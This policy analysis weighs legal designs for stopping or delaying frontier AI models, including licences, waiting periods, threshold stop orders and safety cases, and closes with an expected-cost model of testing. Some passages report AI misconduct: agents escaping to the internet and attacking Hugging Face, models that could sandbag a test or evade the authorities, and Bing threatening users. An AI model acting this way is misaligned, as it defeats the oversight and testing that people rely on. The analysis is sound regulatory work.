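| Licence before release | A plan to release any covered model | The developer shows that the model is safe enough | The model waits until the regulator decides | Against a refusal, with the model still unreleased |
| Notify and wait | The developer's notice that it plans a release | The regulator finds a reason to object | Release becomes lawful after a fixed period, such as 30 days | Against an objection |
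| Stop order at a threshold | A test result or event that the law names in advance | The regulator shows that the threshold was crossed; the developer shows that it has fixed the problem | Immediate, with a review within days | Against the order, which stays in force meanwhile |
| Safety case | The start of a risky stage, such as training, internal use or release | The developer presents an argument, with evidence, that the stage is safe enough | The stage waits until the regulator accepts the case | Against a rejection |

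A developer can win an appeal against a licence refusal and still lose months of sales. But if an appeal automatically lifted a stop order, a developer could continue the dangerous work just by filing one. A law could address both problems by keeping the order in force during the appeal and requiring a specialist tribunal to decide quickly, for example within two weeks. The June export order ended before any court had ruled on it.

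### Licences and waiting periods

ControlAI proposes a regulator that would license developers whose models exceed set levels of computing power and general intelligence. The business committee's plan comes close to licensing for designated high-risk systems, since developers would need an independently scrutinised assessment before deployment and the regulator could prohibit deployment.

A licence would have held back GPT-6 Astra until officials were satisfied, however long that took. A review that took ten months, as the FDA's does for a standard drug, could last longer than a frontier model's useful life, since AISI was testing a successor to GPT-6 Astra within three months. Such a review would also keep the model from companies that want to use it to find and repair flaws in their own software.

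Supporters can answer that officials could start reviewing a model before it is finished, by examining the developer's plans and early checkpoints during training, so that only the last tests remain at the end. Officials could also license limited use first, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done voluntarily by restricting their most dangerous models to selected defenders. Even then, the law would have to set a realistic limit on how often a model may fail, because no number of tests can prove that it will never do something dangerous. Without such a limit, an official could refuse every application.

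A waiting period takes less work from officials, because most models would pass without any action from them. The FDA already uses one for drug trials. De Mooy's maximum review period and the review that President Trump set up in June are also examples, though Trump's is voluntary.

But a fixed period can run out before anyone understands the danger. If OpenAI had given notice on Friday 7 August, when it announced its first finding on Astra, a 30-day wait would have ended on Sunday 6 September. An evaluation lasting the EU code's 20 working days would have finished on Friday 4 September, leaving officials a weekend to read the results and decide. The wait would have delayed the release by three days.

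As with thalidomide, the remedy is to let the regulator pause the deadline until it has the evidence it asked for, with a limit on how often it may do so. Longer notice would also help, and the EU's duty to give notice during training shows that a law can require it.

Licences and waiting periods that apply only to release would also miss research models like the one that led the attack on Hugging Face.

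### Orders at a threshold

Some legislators would set the threshold at artificial superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than people. In September, Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the human rights committee, introduced a bill drafted by ControlAI that would ban developing, deploying or operating such systems. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the bill's definition, which covers systems that could seriously damage British security because they can displace, evade or disable the authorities responsible for it. Parliament scheduled the second reading for 13 November. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law, and this one lacked government support.

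The definition is flawed as a trigger for a stop order because an order may no longer work once a system can disable the authorities that issue it. The bill tries to solve this by letting the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources and other inputs that could contribute to superintelligence. The law's effect would therefore depend on which inputs count as precursors, since a short list might leave out something essential and a long one could cover ordinary data centres and research.

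In the US Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Artificial Superintelligence Ban Act. According to Mondaq's article, the bill would also halt AI development more generally until the country has safety regulations. This would put a very heavy burden on developers, because they could not end the halt by proving anything about a particular model. The halt would last until Congress or a regulator wrote rules, and a divided Congress could prolong it by doing nothing. Other legislators have worked on narrower measures. In June, the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee approved a package that included bills on reporting AI flaws, research resources and education, according to its *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*.

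OpenAI also supports thresholds. TechRadar's *British lawmakers are finally getting serious about AI regulation* reports that in September the company called for mandatory national safety rules, including independent assessments and conditions under which development should slow or stop. It wanted the rules to focus on the largest AI companies. TechRadar notes that rich companies can afford compulsory testing more easily than their rivals, so OpenAI might benefit. This objection is weaker if small companies are exempt, though a company catching up with OpenAI would face the costs just as it became a serious competitor.

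Thresholds have the great advantage that everyone knows in advance what will force officials to act. Their main practical problem is measurement. Suppose a law stops any model that succeeds in at least 30% of attempts at a particular hacking test, and an evaluator makes ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 25% should be free to continue. But the probability that it succeeds three or more times is

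1 − 0.75¹⁰ − 10 × 0.25 × 0.75⁹ − 45 × 0.25² × 0.75⁸ ≈ 0.47.

Officials would wrongly stop it almost half the time, and would wrongly clear a model with a true rate of 35% about 26% of the time. With 100 attempts, the two error rates fall to about 15% and 12%, but a model close to the threshold will always produce disputes. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the one test that counts, or the model might recognise the test and underperform.

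A law can reduce this problem by using events as well as scores as triggers. No statistics are needed to establish that agents have taken control of a developer's server, as OpenAI's agents did before the attack on Hugging Face. The law could also use two levels. A doubtful score would lead to more tests and limits on access, and only a clear one would lead to a ban. OpenAI's first Astra finding, with its "cannot rule out" wording, would have reached the lower level on 7 August and the higher one on 1 September.

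### Safety cases and evaluators inside companies

British law already requires safety cases for offshore oil and gas. An explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988. Under regulations made in 1992, an operator must have a safety case accepted by the regulator before it can run an installation. In the safety case, the operator identifies the ways people could die, explains what will prevent each one, and provides the evidence.

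A developer could do the same for a hacking test. Its main claim might be that the test cannot harm anyone outside the company. The developer would support this with two narrower claims, that agents cannot reach the internet and that staff would stop them in time if they did. Each claim would need evidence, such as a network inspection and a drill in which staff respond to a simulated escape.

This structure gives a regulator a clear reason to intervene when something changes. By 26 May OpenAI knew that agents had reached the internet, so the first of those narrower claims would have been false from that day. Under a safety-case duty, the company would have had to stop the affected tests until it had a new argument, even though nobody had been hurt and nobody yet understood what the agents were doing. The business committee similarly proposed that any material change in a system's capabilities,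 safeguards or use should trigger a reassessment, and that the regulator should restrict or suspend the system if its risks cannot be adequately controlled.

Developers may, however, get better at writing safety cases without making their models safer. They know their models better than officials do and can choose the evidence that suits them. A regulator with a small staff might approve a long, impressive document whose central assumption is wrong, as with the certification of Boeing's 737 MAX.

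The best protection is to have independent people challenge the argument, with enough access to test the assumptions they find least convincing. One way to do this is to put evaluators inside the companies. Amodei proposed this in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September essay with a three-part plan for developing AI at a "balanced rate", according to LBC's *UK 'ill-euipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI*. His November sequel called for legislation that includes risk assessments, testing, auditing, independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of development.

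Evaluators inside a company would give officials information and access but could not stop anything themselves, so they are best treated as an addition to the other designs. They could check each day whether a safety case's assumptions still hold, and report within hours if a threshold is crossed.

Evaluators would be less likely to side with the company, as some bank examiners did, if they were rotated and the regulator paid them. They would also need the right to report to the regulator without the company's approval. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an outside evaluator published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. A company may have good reasons to keep such details from the public, but those reasons do not apply to a regulator that can protect secrets.

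### Foreign developers and public weights

Most of the developers that a British law would need to reach are abroad. The business committee acknowledged that companies in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop the majority of the most advanced models. Google DeepMind, headquartered in London, is an important exception. If an American company ignored a British order to pause a training run in Texas, British officials could not go there and switch off the computers.

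Britain can still set conditions for selling to British customers, as the EU does for its own market. Those conditions can cover what a developer does abroad. American drug regulators, for example, inspect foreign factories that supply American patients. A British regulator could require developers to submit a safety case for their tests, wherever they take place, and suspend the British service of any developer that refused. The effect would depend on how much the British market is worth to the developer.

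Restricting access to the British market would do little to prevent hacking. If a developer left Britain, criminals could still use its model from another country to attack British hospitals, and the hospitals' own security teams would have lost access to it. For this kind of danger, Britain might gain more from requiring developers to give AISI early warning and access than from ordering them to withdraw. The limited reach of British orders is also the best argument for Burnham's compact, because an order to stop training protects everyone only if the country where the training takes place enforces it.

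Models with public weights are even harder to stop. Requiring a licence or safety case can prevent publication if the regulator has jurisdiction over the developer, and the business committee listed stronger safeguards for irreversible releases among the ten gaps. But it noted that Chinese developers are producing more and more open-weight models, which are cheap and easy to adopt. If one of them publishes a dangerous model, a British regulator could forbid companies from building products on it, but attackers would keep their copies.

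Burnham said that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, and that attackers had used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions. Investigators had not established who was responsible. A power to stop frontier developers would not affect tools that attackers already have, so a government with that power would still have to pay for better defences. If it learned of a dangerous AI ability in time, it could use the months before the ability spread to repair the most important systems.

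## The arguments for and against acting on risks developers already see

Every proposal for a power to stop assumes that officials should sometimes act before anyone is certain that a danger is real. Many researchers, investors and politicians reject that assumption, or accept it only for mild measures such as reporting.

### Why the evidence comes late

The evidence dilemma arises because models change faster than researchers can assess their effects. Policymakers who act too early may adopt what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls "ineffective or even harmful interventions", while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report does not say which mistake is worse, because its purpose was to summarise the science rather than recommend policies.

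The dilemma is sharper for some risks than for others. The writers thought that researchers already had robust evidence about AI and software vulnerabilities by the end of 2025. For dangers that depend on future abilities, researchers had to rely on modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theory. The writers also describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's results in pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in the real world. Both alarming and reassuring results may therefore be wrong.

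Waiting to act helps only if evidence arrives in the meantime. Some evidence comes from observing what happens when people use a model. But some exists only if somebody runs a test, and developers have commercial reasons to keep the results to themselves. A government that waits without asking for those results may know little more a year later.

### The dispute over "evidence-based" policy

On 24 September 2024, five days before Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, 17 academics published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024), a short statement on how governments should regulate AI. They wrote that evidence of a risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy", a phrase they did not define. They warned that major laws could do more harm than good if legislators did not understand the risks. They wanted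 researchers to measure marginal risk, which is how much a model adds to what people can already do with older tools such as search engines.

That December, Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, went further in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (Casado, 2024). He argued that governments should keep to their existing rules for computer systems until they understand the marginal risks of AI. He wrote that many people had called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, yet much stronger models had since been in use for years with little effect on security threats. Others had predicted that faked videos would distort the 2024 US presidential election, but he had seen no meaningful example of this.

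*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) responds to those asking for evidence first. It counts Newsom, Representative Zoe Lofgren and the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor among them. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that it is not meaningful to estimate the probability of a disaster from human-level AI, because there are no past cases to learn from.

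Others replied that the available evidence is biased. Researchers know most about harms that are easy to measure, that have happened before, or that companies choose to disclose. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, so other developers could not learn from it. A lack of past harm can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it exploded on its tenth.

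Casper and his co-authors also pointed to industries that had demanded more proof to delay regulation. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay". They added that five of the 17 academics had ties to AI companies that their statement did not disclose, and that one of the five was a vice president at Meta. These are good reasons to check the academics' argument but not to reject it. Companies can abuse a demand for evidence, as the tobacco industry did, but the evidence for some AI risks really is thin.

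Casper and colleagues draw a useful distinction between substantive rules and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do, like a ban on a food ingredient, while process rules govern how they do it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. Casper and colleagues accept that limited knowledge can justify postponing substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason not to postpone process rules, because those would produce the missing knowledge. They list 15 process rules, including registration of frontier models even if nobody outside the developer will use them, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

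The two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues also called for more transparency, suggested a registry of capable models, and wanted an early-warning system that would draw on tests inside laboratories. They proposed agreeing in advance how to respond to each kind of finding. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise asked policymakers to set up "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" for frontier developers.

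Researchers, at least, mostly don't seriously oppose a power to demand information. The dispute is mainly about a power to restrict. A power to require access falls between the two. It is a process rule, but a developer that has to wait 20 working days for officials to finish their tests may lose as much money as it would under a short ban.

Discussion of marginal risk is no longer mostly hypothetical for hacking, although Casado could fairly describe it that way in 2024. AISI has since measured large advances over earlier models, and OpenAI's agents have broken into a real company. Public evidence of marginal risk is still thin for biological weapons.

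### Can developers be left to act on what they know?

The simplest argument for regulatory powers is that a developer sees a danger first and may have strong reasons not to act on it. Delay costs it sales and may let a rival overtake it. In a document filed before its stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", according to techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*.

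Competition can lead a developer to abandon a voluntary safety commitment. Earlier versions of Anthropic's safety policy committed the company to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up, but it dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger, which the company replaced with more flexible responses. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government*.

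The new policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, gives a fuller reason. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This is a reasonable argument for a single company to make, and also a good argument for a rule that binds every company, since one that paused under such a rule would not fall behind. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

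Anthropic continued to show restraint after giving up the pledge. It limited access to Mythos Preview in April, and in November it postponed the first stage of training its next model, due that month, to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that it also paused the general release of new advanced models and promised to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones. Under the February policy, it publishes safety goals with target dates. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met one of these goals, developing an automated method for finding ways past its biological weapons filters, on 6 October, almost three months early.

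Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition can spread good practice. He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This probably works for measures that attract talented staff at modest cost, but it is less likely to work for a long pause, which costs much more. Amodei himself wants legislation.

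Outsiders also cannot check most of this restraint. Techtrenches.dev points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see when training starts, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. It accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because the company disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. A power to demand information, with a penalty for lying, would attach a similar risk to other safety claims.

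### Harms that cannot be undone

Delaying a model is often easier to reverse than releasing it. A developer that holds back a safe model by mistake can release it a month later. But if it publishes the weights of a dangerous model, nobody can get them back, and nobody can recall a pathogen that someone has made and spread with a model's help.

This argument is much weaker for a model that stays on the developer's servers, because the company can still restrict it later, though some harm may already have occurred by then. Officials could therefore reasonably ask for stronger evidence of safety before a developer publishes weights than before it opens a monitored service.

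Delay can do permanent harm too. Attackers may exploit a flaw in a hospital's systems that a better model would have found, and a patient may die before researchers find a treatment. Amodei cites AI's medical benefits as one reason to reject a complete stop to its development. He also thinks careful developers can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

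### False alarms: the case of biology

GPT-2, Casado's example, was a false alarm that did fairly little harm. OpenAI announced the model in February 2019, released larger versions in stages and published the full one that November. Biology is a harder case because the feared harm is far greater and the alarm may have been justified.

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent and, as a precaution, treated it as High capability in biology under its Preparedness Framework, the level below Critical. The company added safeguards even though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Other developers took similar steps that year because their tests could not rule out the danger, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

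In February 2026 the research organisation Active Site published a randomised trial that tested the same worry in a laboratory. It gave 153 novices tasks modelled on the steps needed to make a virus. One group could use the internet and AI models from mid-2025, and the other could use only the internet. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without it.

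This result is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but it does not show that they gave no help. The percentages correspond to 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76, and a difference of one person could easily be chance. A rough 95% range for the effect of AI runs from about 10 percentage points worse to 7 points better, and the upper end would mean that AI had doubled the success rate. The researchers would have needed more than 600 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. The group with AI also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though the differences were too small to rule out chance.

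The trial is also weak evidence about later models or about people with some training, who might get more out of the same advice. But making a virus in a laboratory is only part of building a weapon, so even a clear benefit in the trial would not have shown that a novice could carry out an attack. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked several accounts whose use of its models could have supported the development of biological weapons (McPhillips, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*). This suggests that some people may be trying to develop such weapons, but it does not show how much the models helped them.

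OpenAI's rating may therefore have been a false alarm, though nobody can yet be confident of that. If it was, it did little harm, because OpenAI still released the product. Users lost some answers to harmless biology questions, and the company had to build and run the filters. A regulator that had kept ChatGPT Agent off the market until a trial settled the matter would have done far more harm, and might still be waiting for a result. This supports a law with two levels of response, in which officials order a halt only on strong evidence or before an irreversible release.

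### Warnings that help the company

Developers may also exaggerate dangers. Casado worried that excessive AI policy would lead to regulatory capture, in which established companies shape rules to suit themselves. A warning can also be good advertising, as sceptics said of Anthropic's warning in April. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news of its November delay, 11 days after they began trading.

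The share price is weak evidence of a motive. According to techtrenches.dev, the shares rose about 7% that morning, but it is unclear how much of the rise Amodei's essay caused, because MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global stock indexes at the end of the same day and funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares regardless. The blog still concludes that investors did not see six weeks as a serious cost.

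If companies can profit from warnings, officials should be slow to restrict a whole industry on the basis of one company's fears. A power to require access would let them test the company's claim first, as AISI did with Mythos Preview. Self-interest can also lead a company to keep quiet about a risk, and officials are much less likely to notice that.

### Companies that stop looking

Compulsory reporting can already discourage companies from looking for dangers, and they have more reason not to look if a bad result could stop a product. They could run fewer tests, choose easier ones, or tell staff not to write down their suspicions. This is probably the most serious practical objection to acting on developers' own evidence, because such a law could leave regulators without that evidence.

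Even without an AI law, however, developers already have an incentive not to look for risks. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that if an engineer reports a possible design fault by email, an opposing lawyer may later use the email in court. They cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a 1981 California case about a fire in a Ford Pinto, as an example of a company's internal communications about risk counting against it. Leaving everything to lawsuits would therefore not remove the incentive.

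Compulsory testing is a partial remedy. Casper and colleagues also expect that if companies must document their risks and outsiders can examine the documents, those with poor practices will look bad beside their competitors. Neither measure will make a reluctant company imaginative in looking for risks, and the most valuable findings may come from engineers who follow up something odd that no rule required them to check.

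Regulators can reduce the problem by treating developers that disclose dangers more leniently than those that hide them. A developer that reports a danger early and proposes a sensible limit could keep the rest of its product on the market, while one that hid the same danger would face a halt and a large fine. The size of the difference matters, because if both faced a six-month ban, hiding the danger would be a gamble that made commercial sense.

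### Officials who know less than the company

Shavell's point about knowledge applies strongly here, because a developer usually understands its model better than any official does. Regulated companies can also gain control over a decision by overwhelming officials with the amount and technical complexity of the material they send. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence people submit to American federal agencies, calls this "information capture".

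Governments also compete with developers for the few experts. Dean Ball, for example, advised Singer, Ziosi and their colleagues on their review of California's law and is now at OpenAI.

Governments can build the necessary skill, as AISI has shown, but doing so takes years and steady funding. Officials also need less knowledge to check a company's claims than to design its safeguards. For example, an inspector who doesn't understand how a developer trained its agents can still test whether they can reach the internet from a supposedly closed network. Lack of skill is a stronger objection to a power to restrict developers than to a power to inspect them, because a bad decision to restrict does more damage.

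A government should therefore usually build up its testers before it relies on them to stop models. But it cannot put off the power to restrict models until its testers are perfect, and testers who are not allowed to examine real models will improve slowly.

### If someone else will soon release the same thing

Halting one model achieves less if similar models will soon be available elsewhere. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If the gap were the same for dangerous abilities, an attacker denied access to a closed model in September could have an open-weight equivalent without any filters by January.

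The estimate describes general ability, so the gap may be longer or shorter for a particular danger. Holding back a closed model could also lengthen the gap, because rivals could not train on its answers.

Even a four-month delay can be valuable if defenders use it to repair software, but it would achieve little against a danger that has no quick defence. Officials who halt a model should therefore be able to say what they expect to happen during the delay. If they expect nothing useful to happen, the halt would only postpone the harm and keep defenders from using the model in the meantime.

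### How likely must the danger be?

An example with invented figures shows how these arguments combine. Suppose a developer has seen a sign of danger in a new model, and releasing the model will cause $50 billion of harm if the danger is real. Officials can order a test, which costs $1 billion in delay. The test catches 80% of real dangers but wrongly flags 20% of safe models. If it flags the model, officials halt the release, which costs another $3 billion and prevents all the harm.

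Let p be the probability that the danger is real. Immediate release has an expected cost, in billions of dollars, of

50p.

Testing first always costs 1. If the danger is real, there is an 80% chance of a halt, which costs 3, and a 20% chance that the test misses the danger, which costs 50. If the model is safe, there is a 20% chance of an unnecessary halt. The expected cost is therefore

1 + p(0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 50) + (1 − p)(0.2 × 3) = 1.6 + 11.8p.

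The two costs are equal when 50p = 1.6 + 11.8p, which gives p = 1.6/38.2, or about 4%. If the danger is more likely than that, testing first is better than immediate release.

Now suppose that a halt prevents only half the harm, because attackers will soon have a similar model from someone else. A halt in response to a real danger then costs 3 + 25 = 28, and the expected cost of testing becomes

1 + p(0.8 × 28 + 0.2 × 50) + (1 − p)(0.2 × 3) = 1.6 + 31.8p.

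This equals 50p when p is about 9%. If similar models exist, the level of suspicion needed to justify a test roughly doubles, but testing can still be worthwhile.

If officials in this example test 1,000 models and 5% are dangerous, the test flags 40 of the 50 dangerous models and 190 of the 950 safe ones, so more than four in five of the halted models are safe. Testing is still worthwhile because the average cost per model is about $2.2 billion, compared with $2.5 billion for immediate release. A record of mostly false alarms, like the one Casado describes, therefore does not by itself show that precautions were a mistake.

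Some of the figures affect the answer much more than others. The table changes one figure at a time from the original example.

| Change | Testing beats immediate release when p is above |
|---|---|
| None | about 4% |
| A halt prevents only half the harm | about 9% |
| The test wrongly flags 50% of safe models | about 6% |
| The test catches only 40% of real dangers | about 8% |
| A halt costs $30 billion | about 32% |
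| Release would cause $5 billion of harm | about 73% |
| Release would cause $500 billion of harm | about 0.4% |

An expensive halt raises the threshold for acting more than a poor test does. This supports limited responses, such as restricting a model to vetted users, as long as they prevent most of the harm. The size of the harm matters most, so a test that would be excessive for a model the developer can withdraw quickly might be essential before the developer releases a model's weights.

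When officials strongly suspect a danger, halting at once can cost less than testing first. In the original example, a halt costs $3 billion, and testing first has a higher expected cost when p is above about 12%, because the test misses a fifth of real dangers. Officials could then test the model during the halt and lift the halt if the results were good.

The $5 billion row also applies to a developer that would bear all the costs of delay but expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm. The developer would gain from testing only if it thought the danger was at least about 73% likely, while society would gain from testing once the likelihood reached 4%. If the developer put the chance at 20%, it could release the model untested without misjudging the risk or breaking any law, and still impose an expected loss on everyone else.

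Nobody can calculate p precisely for a new danger, as Narayanan and Kapoor's objection implies. Officials may not need to, because they only have to judge whether p is above or below the threshold. But they can't judge even that from a phrase such as "cannot rule out", which could mean 1% or 50%. In this example, 1% would justify immediate release and 50% would justify an immediate halt.
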